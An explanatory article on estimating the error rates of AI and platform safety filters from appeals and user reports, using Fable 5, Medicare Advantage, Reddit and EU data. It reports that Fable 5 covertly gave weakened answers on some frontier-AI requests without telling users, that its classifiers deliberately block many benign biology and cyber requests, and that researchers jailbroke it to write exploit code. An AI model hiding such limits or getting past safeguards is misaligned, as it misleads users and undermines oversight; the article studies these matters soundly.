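# Estimating the error rates of safety filters from appeals and user reports

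## What counts as a filter error, and which errors do appeals and reports reveal?

A safety filter decides whether to block or allow each case, such as a message to an AI model, a post on a social network or a whole account. A block may be a refusal, a removal, a ban or a switch to a weaker model. Many filters are classifiers, automated systems that learn from examples to recognize prohibited material, and some also use human reviewers. All of them make errors, blocking some things that the rules permit and allowing some that the rules forbid.

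The people who run a filter can see its decisions, but not which of them are wrong. They usually learn of mistakes through appeals and reports. Someone whose request, post or account the filter blocked may appeal, which means asking for a second look, and someone who comes across harmful material that the filter allowed may report it. Companies count these appeals and reports, but whether they can calculate a valid error rate directly from the counts depends on which errors are never appealed or reported.

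### Four outcomes and three rates

A case is either acceptable or violating, and the filter either blocks it or allows it. The counts below are invented and assume a filter that handles a million requests.

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 4,000 (right block) | 1,000 (miss) | 5,000 |
| Acceptable | 6,000 (wrong block) | 989,000 (right pass) | 995,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

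The *wrongful-block share* is the fraction of blocks that the stated policy did not require, here 6,000 of 10,000, or 60%. The *false positive rate* is the fraction of acceptable cases that the filter blocked, here 6,000 of 995,000, or 0.6%. *Recall* is the fraction of violating cases that the filter blocked, here 4,000 of 5,000, or 80%.

The wrongful-block share divides the 6,000 mistakes by the number of blocks, while the false positive rate divides the same mistakes by the number of acceptable requests, so the share is about a hundred times larger. The ratio of the share to the rate always equals the number of acceptable requests divided by the number of blocks, so it is large whenever violations are rare and the filter blocks few requests. A company and its critic could therefore both be right if the company advertised that its filter stops only six acceptable requests in a thousand and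 the critic replied that most of its blocks are mistakes.

The share of blocks that are wrongful also changes with the number of violations, even if the filter stays the same. With recall at 80% and the false positive rate at 0.6%, the share rises to about 94% if violations fall from 5,000 per million to 500, and drops to about 13% if they rise to 50,000. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because the filter in the table gets 99.3% of cases right, while a filter that blocked nothing would get 99.5%.

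Companies often publish a fourth number, the block rate, which is blocks divided by all traffic. When Anthropic launched its AI model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it announced that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. This figure belongs in the bottom row of the table because it combines correct and incorrect blocks, and it can't be split into the two rows above without more information.

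### Wrong by which standard?

The table assumes that someone can tell an acceptable case from a violating one. The two obvious standards for this are the written policy and the harm the case would actually do, and they can disagree. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), warns that no policy captures every real situation, so a decision that follows the rules can still be objectionable or harmful. The guide also lists an error that the table leaves out, in which the moderator is right to act but takes the wrong action or applies the wrong rule.

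Fable 5 shows how much the definition of a filter error can matter. Its classifiers watch for requests about cyberattacks, among other things, and when one fires, an older and less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets these classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign. Anthropic calls this band of requests the "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin is there because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests, and people also trick them with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks. With a large enough margin, a request that gets through because of a small mistake or a minor jailbreak is still harmless.

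A programmer who wanted help with debugging and got the weaker model could reasonably call a block inside the margin an error, even though the operator designed the filter to work that way. A fuller account that Anthropic published in July sorts cyber requests into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and for now "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, which both attackers and defenders practice. Many "low-risk dual use" requests should pass, though the company still blocks a large fraction of them. The classifiers are not meant to target benign uses, including debugging, and Anthropic calls blocks of those uses false positives even though the margin that produces them is intentional. In its documentation for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Taken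 literally, that wording leaves it unclear whether a benign request inside an intentional margin counts.

This ambiguity can change the headline numbers. Suppose that 4,500 of the 6,000 wrong blocks in the table fell inside a deliberate margin, and that the filter blocked every request in that margin. If the margin counts as part of the policy, those 4,500 blocks become right, so the wrongful-block share falls from 60% to 15% and recall rises from 80% to 89%, with no change to the filter. The question is sharper in biology, where Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all queries when it launched Fable 5, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company narrowed the filter in August but went on blocking professional work such as drug development. If errors are judged by harm, blocking a chemist who is designing a medicine is an error, but the policy calls for that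 block and Anthropic does not count it among its false positives.

Whether something counts as a miss also depends on the standard. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and have it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. This was a miss by the safeguards' design, but Anthropic argued that it was borderline because much weaker models could do the same and the work was routine for defenders. The US government took it seriously enough to impose export controls after learning of the researchers' report. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign coding requests, a tradeoff that operators of filters commonly make.

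### How a wrong block becomes a recorded one

Under a settled standard for errors, a wrong block appears in the operator's statistics only if the person notices it, has a way to appeal, appeals, gets a review, and wins. The chance of this is the product of the chances at each of the five steps, given that the case got that far. If four in five cases passed each step, which is generous, only about a third would appear in the statistics (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

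Users do not always notice that their posts have been removed. On Reddit, a discussion site, volunteer moderators can remove a post without telling its author. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) sampled recent Reddit posts, waited three hours, and wrote to the users whose posts moderators had removed. Of the 907 people whose answers they kept, 41.8% had not noticed the removal until the message arrived. The figure is rough, because some would surely have found out later and only 8.2% of those contacted replied. It also covers both rightful and wrongful removals, since the researchers could not judge which were which. Still, a removed post stays visible on its author's own profile page, which makes the removal easy to miss.

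AI filters vary in how much they tell the user. When a filter on Fable 5 switches a conversation to another model, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The checks also cover files, search results and other material that the model reads, so users can be blocked because of text they never typed, and may have little idea whether the block was a mistake. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that at launch the model also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building frontier AI systems without telling the user. Those users would have had no particular reason to complain. Anthropic put the affected traffic at roughly 0.03%, or 300 in every million requests, and promised after a day of protest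 to make the limits visible.

Users also need a way to complain. Anthropic lets the holder of a banned account log in and submit an appeal form, and asks people who dispute a warning to send an email. For a single blocked request, the help page offers a feedback button, and the company uses those reports to narrow its safeguards. TSPA calls this kind of channel a disagreement report, in which the user flags a decision without any promise that someone will re-examine it. Where that is the only channel, complaints about individual blocks don't lead to verdicts, so it is impossible to compute an *overturn rate*, the fraction of decided appeals in which the operator reversed the block.

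Most of the selection probably happens at the third step, when the user decides whether to appeal. TSPA's *User Appeals* describes the people who appeal as those who sincerely believe they broke no rule and care enough about the outcome. Blatant violators rarely appeal, except perhaps in protest. A single button leads to many appeals with little chance of success, while a long form deters people who doubt that anyone will listen. Appeals therefore miss wrong blocks that mattered little to the user, and those that affected people who don't trust the process. On Fable 5, a user can also reword the message and try again, or accept the weaker model's answer, and either may take less work than complaining.

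Some platforms automatically reject appeals without review if they arrive too late, if a heavier penalty makes them irrelevant, or if the user has abused the system before. Reviews can also be wrong, since platforms commonly use the same tools, and sometimes the same reviewers, as they did for the original decision. A review that closely follows the original process will tend to repeat its mistake, and the platform then records the wrong block as confirmed correct.

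Reviewers also make the opposite error on appeal, restoring some material that did break the rules. As TSPA notes, platforms may judge an old case by the current policy, because it is impractical to keep reviewers trained in past versions. A successful appeal may therefore result from a change in the rule, and successful appeals may jump after a policy update even if the filter's accuracy has not changed.

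### How a miss becomes a report

A miss takes more steps to come to light than a wrongful block, because the person who received the filter's decision was not wronged by it. Someone has to come across the material, recognize it as a violation, find a way to report it, do so, and persuade a reviewer. On a public platform, bystanders can do this. In a private conversation with an AI model, the only witness is often the user who asked for forbidden help and got it, and who has no motive to report it. These misses tend to surface when someone looks for them, as Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic has since opened a program in which security researchers can submit jailbreaks for review.

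Reports from bystanders don't always reveal misses either. TSPA describes the case of Toy Freaks, one of the hundred most viewed YouTube channels in 2017, which featured in press coverage of disturbing videos aimed at children. Several users said they had reported the channel and nothing had happened. YouTube removed it after the press took up the story. If those users were right, the reports existed but the reviews failed, so a count of *confirmed* reports would have shown no miss.

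Some companies let people appeal decisions about content they reported. *Appeals by Reporters*, one of the transparency pages of Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, covers people who challenge the decision on a notice they submitted, such as a finding that the content was not actionable. When Automattic approves an appeal, it reverses or alters the earlier decision, which can amount to acknowledging that it wrongly allowed the content. These appeals only reveal errors in material that someone had already reported.

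### Selective labels and missing answers

Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, because the correct answer (the "label") is available only for cases that an earlier decision or choice singled out. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a small-loans company that wanted to test an automated system against its loan officers. The data showed whether borrowers repaid the loans that officers had granted, but nobody could check whether a refusal had been a mistake, because there was no loan to repay. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduced the term and made the same point about bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant.

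The distortion can be severe. Doctors confirm certain heart conditions only in patients they select for an invasive test. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on heart tracings from tested patients. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients but 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance, among untested patients. The size of the drop is uncertain because the untested patients had no confirmed diagnosis, so the researchers had to score the models against later cardiac events instead.

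How much missing answers distort an estimate depends on why they are missing. *What is the difference between missing completely at random* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) uses medical records to explain the two main possibilities. Doctors measure blood pressure more often in older people and people with heart disease, who also tend to have higher readings, so the recorded values are too high on average. The data are still *missing at random* (MAR) if, among people of the same age and heart health, those with and without a reading have similar blood pressure. In general, MAR means that among cases with the same recorded features, whether the answer is available does not depend on the answer. The name is misleading because the gaps are not random overall.

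With body weight, by contrast, a doctor can see that a patient is overweight and is more likely to weigh them for that reason. Even among people whose records otherwise match, heavier people are more likely to have a recorded weight. Such data are *missing not at random* (MNAR), meaning that whether a value is recorded depends on the value itself. Bhaskaran and Smeeth stress that the recorded data cannot show whether data are MNAR, because the answer depends on the unrecorded values.

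Appeals normally resemble the weight example. Suppose two Fable 5 users with similar accounts send nearly the same request to probe a network for weaknesses, and both get blocked. One has a contract to test that network and the other is planning a break-in. Anthropic notes that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorization. The users have this information, but it isn't available to the filter. If TSPA is right about who complains, the tester is more likely to appeal than the attacker, and nothing in the operator's database explains the difference. The link between guilt and appealing may sometimes be weak. In the Reddit survey, 36.9% of those who commented on their removal did not understand the reason for it, and people who cannot tell whether they broke a rule can hardly base their decision to appeal on whether they did. But such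 confusion would have to be very common to make appeals independent of guilt.

Reports have the same defect. People report a cruel post because it is cruel, so among posts that look alike in the operator's records, the violating ones are more likely to be reviewed. Among violations, those that strangers can see and recognize are more likely to be reported, and a fraud may draw no reports if its victims have not yet noticed it.

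## How far can an overturn rate be from the true error rate?

The overturn rate, which is the share of appealed blocks that an operator reverses, would match the share of all blocks that are wrong if wrongly and rightly blocked people were equally likely to appeal. In that case, reversing half of the appealed blocks would mean that half of all blocks were wrong. Usually the two groups appeal at different rates, and the gap between the overturn rate and the wrongful-block share depends on how much those rates differ.

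### From all blocks to appealed blocks

Suppose two filters each block 10,000 requests, and reviewers always reach the correct verdict on appeal. Filter A is wrong in 5% of its blocks, and 20% of the people it wrongly blocks appeal, compared with 1% of those it rightly blocks. Filter B is wrong in 40% of its blocks, but only 1% of the people it wrongly blocks appeal, compared with 3% of those it rightly blocks. This could happen if spammers use scripts to appeal every block while ordinary users rarely appeal.

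| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | 500 | 4,000 |
| Appeals against wrong blocks | 100 | 40 |
| Appeals against right blocks | 95 | 180 |
| Overturn rate | 100 of 195 (51%) | 40 of 220 (18%) |

Anyone who compared the overturn rates would prefer Filter B, even though it makes eight times as many wrong blocks as the other filter. Comparing the number of appeals would not expose the problem either, since the two operators receive 195 and 220.

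The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let *w* be the wrongful-block share, *a* the probability that a wrongly blocked person appeals, and *b* the probability that a rightly blocked person does. Of all blocks, a fraction *wa* are wrong and lead to an appeal, and a fraction (1 − *w*)*b* are right and lead to an appeal. With accurate review, the operator reverses all of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, so the odds that an appeal succeeds are

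*wa* / [(1 − *w*)*b*] = [*w* / (1 − *w*)] × [*a* / *b*].

The first bracket on the right is the odds that a block is wrong, among all blocks. The second is the *appeal ratio*, the probability that a wrongly blocked person appeals divided by the probability that a rightly blocked person does. The odds that an appealed block is wrong therefore equal the odds for all blocks times the appeal ratio. This is Bayes' theorem, with an appeal treated like a positive result on a medical test. For Filter A, the odds are 5/95 × 20 ≈ 1.05, a probability of 51%. For Filter B, they are 40/60 × 1/3 ≈ 0.22, or 18%.

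Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If both groups became twice as likely to appeal, the operator would get twice as many appeals and the same overturn rate. More appeals therefore don't remove the distortion by themselves, although the ratio has to approach 1 if nearly everyone appeals.

Dividing by the appeal ratio instead of multiplying gives the wrongful-block share that lies behind an overturn rate:

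| Overturn rate | Share wrong if appeal ratio is 1/3 | If it is 1 | If it is 4 | If it is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 75% | 90% | 75% | 43% | 13% |
| 90% | 96% | 90% | 69% | 31% |

Trends can mislead in the same way as levels. Suppose the operator of Filter B halves its wrongful-block share to 20% and also starts sending clearer notices, so that 10% of wrongly blocked people appeal instead of 1%. Its overturn rate rises from 18% to 45%, so the filter seems to have become worse even though it improved. A trend is informative only if the appeal ratio stays roughly constant. In that case, if the odds that an appeal succeeds halve, the odds that a block is wrong have halved too.

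Reviewers also make mistakes. If a fraction *p* of appealed blocks were wrong, and reviewers reverse a fraction *s* of those and a fraction *f* of the rest, the overturn rate is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). A large *f* can push the overturn rate well above what the appeal ratio alone would produce.

### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

To find the appeal ratio for a real system, you need an independent measurement of how many blocks are wrong. Such a measurement exists for Medicare Advantage, the part of the US health program for older and disabled people that private insurers run. The insurers can refuse to approve a treatment in advance (a denial of *prior authorization*) or refuse to pay for one already given. Patients and their doctors can appeal.

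*Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018), a report by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, found an overturn rate of 75%. From 2014 to 2016, insurers fully or partly reversed about 649,000 of the 863,000 denials that people appealed to them. People appealed only 1.1% of all denials (1.1 million of 101.1 million), counting appeals that went straight to outside reviewers.

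*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a later report from the same office, the HHS Office of Inspector General, measured the wrongful-block share. The office randomly sampled 250 prior-authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, sampling separately from insurers with many denials and insurers with few. Coding experts checked each case against Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians judged medical necessity where it was in doubt. The office estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met the rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%).

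An overturn rate of 75% means odds of 3, and a wrongful-block share of 13.3% means odds of about 0.15. Both figures could be accurate if patients with a valid claim were about 20 times as likely to appeal as patients without one. This appeal ratio could be anywhere from 12 to 31, depending on where the share lies in its confidence interval.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, however. The appeals date from three to five years before the sample, and 82% of the reversed denials were refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. The inspector general also sampled payment denials in 2019 and estimated that 18% were wrong, which would bring the appeal ratio down to about 14. A reversal also does not always mean that the original denial was a mistake. An insurer may correctly refuse a claim that lacks a referral, then pay it once the appeal supplies the referral. The inspector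 general did not review medical records for the 2018 report, so it could not separate these cases from real errors.

Even the 13% depends on the standard used to judge denials. Some insurers had applied criteria of their own that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an x-ray before a CT scan. The inspector general counted these denied requests as meeting the coverage rules but could not determine whether Medicare's administrators would consider all of the denials improper.

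Appeal data from 2019 are a closer match. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF, reports that people appealed 7.5% of prior-authorization denials in 2019 and won, at least in part, more than 80% of the time. With these numbers the formula gives an appeal ratio of at least 26, but another figure in the audit casts doubt on this ratio.

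Of every 1,000 prior-authorization denials in 2019, people appealed about 75, and insurers reversed at least 60. If all 60 had been wrong, the auditors should have found about 60 per 1,000 that were both wrong and reversed. They estimated only 28, counting reversals within three months. So perhaps half of the successful appeals challenged denials that the auditors would have called correct, probably because many appeals brought new evidence. The comparison is rough, because some reversals may have come after the three months, and KFF's figures cover more insurers and a whole year.

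The appeal ratio can also be estimated without assuming that every reversal corrected an error. Insurers reversed every appealed wrong denial in the sample, so the 28 reversals suggest that people appealed about 28 of the 133 wrong denials per 1,000, or 21%. People also appealed 47 of the 867 correct denials, or 5%. The appeal ratio is then about 4. Selection raises the proportion of wrong denials from 13% among all denials to about 37% among appealed ones, and reversals of correct denials account for the rest of the increase to the 80% overturn rate.

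This estimate is rough. The 28 has a confidence interval of 14 to 57, which gives appeal ratios of about 1.5 to 21 if nothing else changes. A ratio of 20 is possible but near the upper limit of what the better-matched data allow. In any case, about four-fifths of the wrong denials were still in place after three months.

The official appeal counts also leave out many corrections. In 2018 insurers reversed 258,524 payment denials on appeal, less than 0.5% of the 56.2 million they issued. Yet in the 2019 sample, an estimated 6.3% of payment denials were both wrong and reversed within three months. This is probably because doctors and hospitals under contract with an insurer use its separate dispute procedure, so counting only formal appeals would miss most of the errors that insurers had acknowledged.

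Overturn rates also vary widely within the program. In 2016 they ranged from 0% to 100% across contracts, and appeal rates ranged from 0% to 40.5%. According to KFF, the overturn rate in 2024 was 51.0% for Kaiser, where people appealed only 1.6% of denials, and 95.5% for Centene. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed 19.6% of the ambulance denials issued in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials and won 63.9% of those appeals. The higher success rate for equipment could mean that people with weak cases rarely appeal those denials, or that reviewers make more mistakes about equipment.

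Overturn rates may also depend on what happens after an unsuccessful appeal. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives overturn rates of 67% among large Medicare Advantage insurers, 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people with low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that this prospect leads insurers to check their denials more carefully on appeal. If so, part of the difference between 67% and 43% reflects stricter review, and the filter with the higher overturn rate may not have a higher error rate.

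### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

The often-repeated claim that an AI algorithm used in Medicare Advantage has a 90% error rate also comes from an overturn rate. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need after a hospital stay by comparing the patient with a database of six million others. In November 2023 the estates of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, alleging that it used the algorithm to override doctors and cut off care. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses the company of relying on a model that it "knows has a 90% error rate". *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) points out that the claim was still circulating as breaking news nearly three years later.

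The complaint explains the figure only by alleging that insurers or federal administrative judges reverse over 90% of denials. It makes this allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but does not claim to know firsthand. The allegation must mean 90% of appealed denials, although its wording covers all denials, because the complaint also estimates that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those numbers, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would review the other 9,980.

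If the appeal ratio were 4, a 90% overturn rate would mean that 69% of denials were wrong, and if it were 20, the share would be 31%. Both shares would still be alarming, and the true share could even exceed 90%. The plaintiffs argue that illness, lack of knowledge and lack of money keep patients from appealing. If the patients who most need care are also the least able to fight for it, the appeal ratio could be below 1. Appeals can also understate errors if the reviewer upholds wrong denials. Gene Lokken appealed when UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care, and the company turned him down. His estate maintains that the denial was wrong, but it would count as correct in an overturn rate based on that review.

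The 0.2% appeal rate is also doubtful. The complaint takes it from a KFF study of insurance marketplace plans, which are a different market from Medicare Advantage. The inspector general's rate for Medicare Advantage is 1.1%, several times higher, and the rate for prior-authorization denials is higher still. But even a better appeal rate would not justify the 90% figure without evidence about who appeals. The inspector general's audit found wrongful denials of nursing and rehabilitation stays, but its sample contained too few to estimate how common they were.

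The denominator is also a problem. Even if 90% of denials were wrong, that figure would be a wrongful-block share, not the algorithm's error rate. The error rate also depends on the algorithm's predictions for patients whose care the insurer approves, and the number of good predictions among those could be large or small.

Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that owns the algorithm's developer, has said the tool is not used to make coverage determinations. UnitedHealth describes it as a guide to the help a patient may need and says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. It considers the suit meritless.

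Clough's *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (2025) reported that a federal judge let the patients pursue claims for breach of contract in February 2025. The case was still in the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for permission to represent a class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Even a trial might not produce an error rate. One measure of damages proposed in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) is the extra premium customers paid for a review process they did not get, and calculating it may not require re-examining individual denials.

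### A five-minute form that tripled the success rate

In the insurance data, the appeal ratio is hard to separate from differences between insurers, treatments and review procedures. An experiment on Reddit isolated one influence on the ratio, the effort an appeal takes. For *AppealMod* (2023), Atreja, Im and colleagues worked with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members. Over four months in 2022, 880 banned users asked to return. The researchers randomly assigned 438 of them to the usual process, in which moderators see the user's message immediately.

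The other 442 got a reply from a bot with a link to a form. They had to describe what they had done, say which rule had led to the ban and whether they would behave differently in future, and pick out which of five sample comments the community should allow. Moderators saw the appeal only if the user finished the form, which took a median of just under five minutes.

| | Usual process | Form |
|---|---|---|
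| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of appeals seen | 11% | 32% |

The success rate tripled, even though the same moderators ran the same community and users were randomly assigned to get the form. The form multiplied the odds of success by nearly four. If the moderators judged both groups by the same standard, the odds identity implies that the form also multiplied the appeal ratio by nearly four, where the ratio is based on whether users deserve to return rather than whether they were wrongly banned.

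The pattern of dropouts supports that reading. About 33% of users whose first message was civil completed the form, compared with only 9% of those whose first message was toxic, as classified by an automated score. The researchers had also trained a simple model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict success from the wording of the first message, and users whose appeals had a better predicted chance of success were more likely to finish the form. Users wrote their first message before the bot replied, so the form could not have influenced its wording.

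The experiment does not measure wrongful bans. Moderators wanted to know whether users had reflected on their behavior and understood the rules, so a grant often meant a second chance for someone whose ban had been justified. The form gave moderators more information, which could have changed some verdicts as well as the mix of appeals. It may also have kept some deserving users from getting a second chance. The difference between 48 and 42 grants was not statistically significant, but with so few grants, even a drop of a third would have been hard to detect. The researchers worried that people whose first language isn't English might find the form harder to complete.

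The size of the effect matters more than these details to someone reading published statistics. An operator could triple its overturn rate by adding a short appeal form, or cut it sharply by replacing the form with a button, without changing what it blocks.

### Why the European figures do not rank platforms

The largest collection of overturn rates comes from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act gives users the right to contest what online platforms do to their posts and accounts. *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (European Commission, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal procedures over two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Those reversals are a substantial benefit to users, but the 30% could correspond to a wrongful-block share of 2% if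 the appeal ratio is 20, or 56% if it is 1/3.

The average also hides large differences between services. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the figures that very large platforms reported about themselves for the second half of 2025. By this tally the platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, with a spread that included the following services:

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
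|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

The gap between YouTube's and SHEIN's reversal rates has several possible explanations other than filter accuracy. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing that the law provides to a "self-graded error rate". If it were an error rate, YouTube's filters would be about ten times as accurate as SHEIN's. But SHEIN, Google Shopping and Amazon deal with product listings, and a seller may be able to settle a dispute with a document that the platform did not have. Sellers also have income at stake, which may lead those with a good case to appeal.

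YouTube seems to face a different mix of complaints. In the same six months it issued 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", over 90% of all such suspensions in Maynard's tally. If those complaints really were unfounded, many people with hopeless cases appeal to YouTube, which lowers its appeal ratio and its overturn rate no matter how accurate its filters are. If they weren't, YouTube may be too quick to dismiss complaints, which would also lower the overturn rate.

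Differences in who appeals are unlikely to explain all of the variation in overturn rates. If SHEIN and YouTube had the same wrongful-block share and both reviewed complaints accurately, their appeal ratios would have to differ by a factor of about 135, while the Reddit form changed the odds by a factor of four. The services probably do differ in how often they are wrong, but the reports aren't enough to separate this from differences in evidence, review and users. The services also define complaints differently, and some report separate figures for advertising. Google disclosed no outcomes for Search, which received 17.8 million complaints, more than any other service in the table.

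Platforms do much worse before outside bodies, which can hear disputes that the internal procedure has not resolved. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned 52% of the closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission. Maynard found that in the second half of the year, very large platforms as a whole lost 6,641 of 7,770 decided disputes, or 85.5%. The two figures cover different sets of cases, so the rise is not necessarily a trend.

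Platforms evidently rejected thousands of good complaints, but the 85.5% loss rate could be far above the share of all rejected complaints that deserved to succeed. The platforms turned down about 27.6 million internal complaints in those six months, roughly 3,500 for every dispute that an outside body decided. The odds identity applies again, this time to the choice to take a rejected complaint further. If 10% of the rejected complaints deserved to succeed, people with good cases would have to be about 53 times as likely to go on as people with bad ones to produce that loss rate. If 30% deserved to succeed, they would have to be about 14 times as likely. Both ratios seem possible when so few people persist.

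In Medicare Advantage, when an insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer automatically, which removes part of this choice. From 2014 to 2016, independent reviewers at the various levels overturned 10% to 27% of the denials they considered, far below the European rates. Overturn rates should be lower when weak cases reach the outside reviewer along with strong ones, but insurance claims and social media posts are too different for a direct comparison, and patients still had to decide whether to go on to the highest levels.

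## What do appeals prove, whoever files them?

The gap between an overturn rate and the wrongful-block share depends on the appeal ratio, which operators rarely know. But the counts of blocks, appeals and reversals rule out some values of the wrongful-block share whatever the appeal ratio is. The economist Charles Manski developed a general method for finding the range of values that remain possible. He first works out the range without any assumption about the missing answers, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how far each narrows it.

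### Counting unappealed bans both ways

Anthropic publishes all the counts about its account bans that this method needs. According to the July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Suppose for now that reviewers decided every appeal correctly and that all the appeals concerned these bans. Then 42,000 of the bans were wrong and 356,000 were right. Nobody appealed the other 11 million, so any of those could be right or wrong.

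If all 11 million were right, only the 42,000 overturned bans were wrong, or 0.4% of the total. If all 11 million were wrong, about 11,044,000 bans were wrong, or 97%. From these counts alone, the share of wrongful bans could be anywhere between 0.4% and 97%.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the general formula from the law of total probability. Let *r* be the fraction of bans that people appealed, *p* the fraction of appealed bans that were wrong, and *q* the fraction of unappealed bans that were wrong. The wrongful-block share is then

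*w* = *pr* + *q*(1 − *r*).

The appeal records give *p* and *r*, but *q* could be anything from 0 to 1. So *w* lies between *pr* and *pr* + (1 − *r*), and the width of this range is 1 − *r*, the fraction of bans that nobody appealed.

Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't narrow as the sample grows. Anthropic banned about eight times as many accounts in early 2026 as in late 2025, but the range was between 96 and 97 percentage points wide in both periods because people appealed roughly 3.5% of bans each time.

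In 1954, before Manski's work, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of people who don't answer surveys, though Cochran later decided that the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. The upper end of Anthropic's range supports Cochran's view, since a limit of 97% excludes almost nothing. The lower end is more informative because, if the reversals were genuine, it means at least 42,000 people or organizations lost their accounts by mistake.

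### Adding an assumption about who appeals

One way to get a single number is to assume that unappealed bans are wrong as often as appealed ones. The wrongful-block share then equals the overturn rate, 10.6%. This assumption is a simple form of missing-at-random, which Manski considers rarely credible outside a well-run randomized experiment.

A weaker assumption is that wrongly banned people are at least as likely to appeal as rightly banned people. The appeal ratio is then at least 1, so the wrongful-block share can't be higher than the overturn rate. This narrows the range to 0.4% to 10.6%, or 42,000 to 1.2 million accounts.

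Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when health services had tested very few people. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) calculates that, without assumptions about the untested, the infection rate in three places could have been anywhere in a range more than 98 percentage points wide. The paper then assumes that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was reasonable given the criteria for getting a test. This lowers the upper limit to the infection rate among the tested.

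That infection rate has to include infected people who tested negative, and the error rate for bans likewise has to include wrong bans that reviewers upheld. If a tenth of the 356,000 upheld bans were wrong, the upper limit would rise from 10.6% to 19.5%.

It is also possible to choose an assumption between these extremes. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) sets limits on how selective testing was, and limits on the appeal ratio work in the same way. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends starting with the data alone and reporting what each further assumption does to the range. For Anthropic's bans, still taking the reviews as correct, the results are:

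| Assumption about the appeal ratio | Lowest wrongful-block share | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 97% |
| At least 1/3 | 0.4% | 26% |
| At least 1 | 0.4% | 10.6% |
| Between 1 and 20 | 0.6% | 10.6% |
| Exactly 1 | 10.6% | 10.6% |

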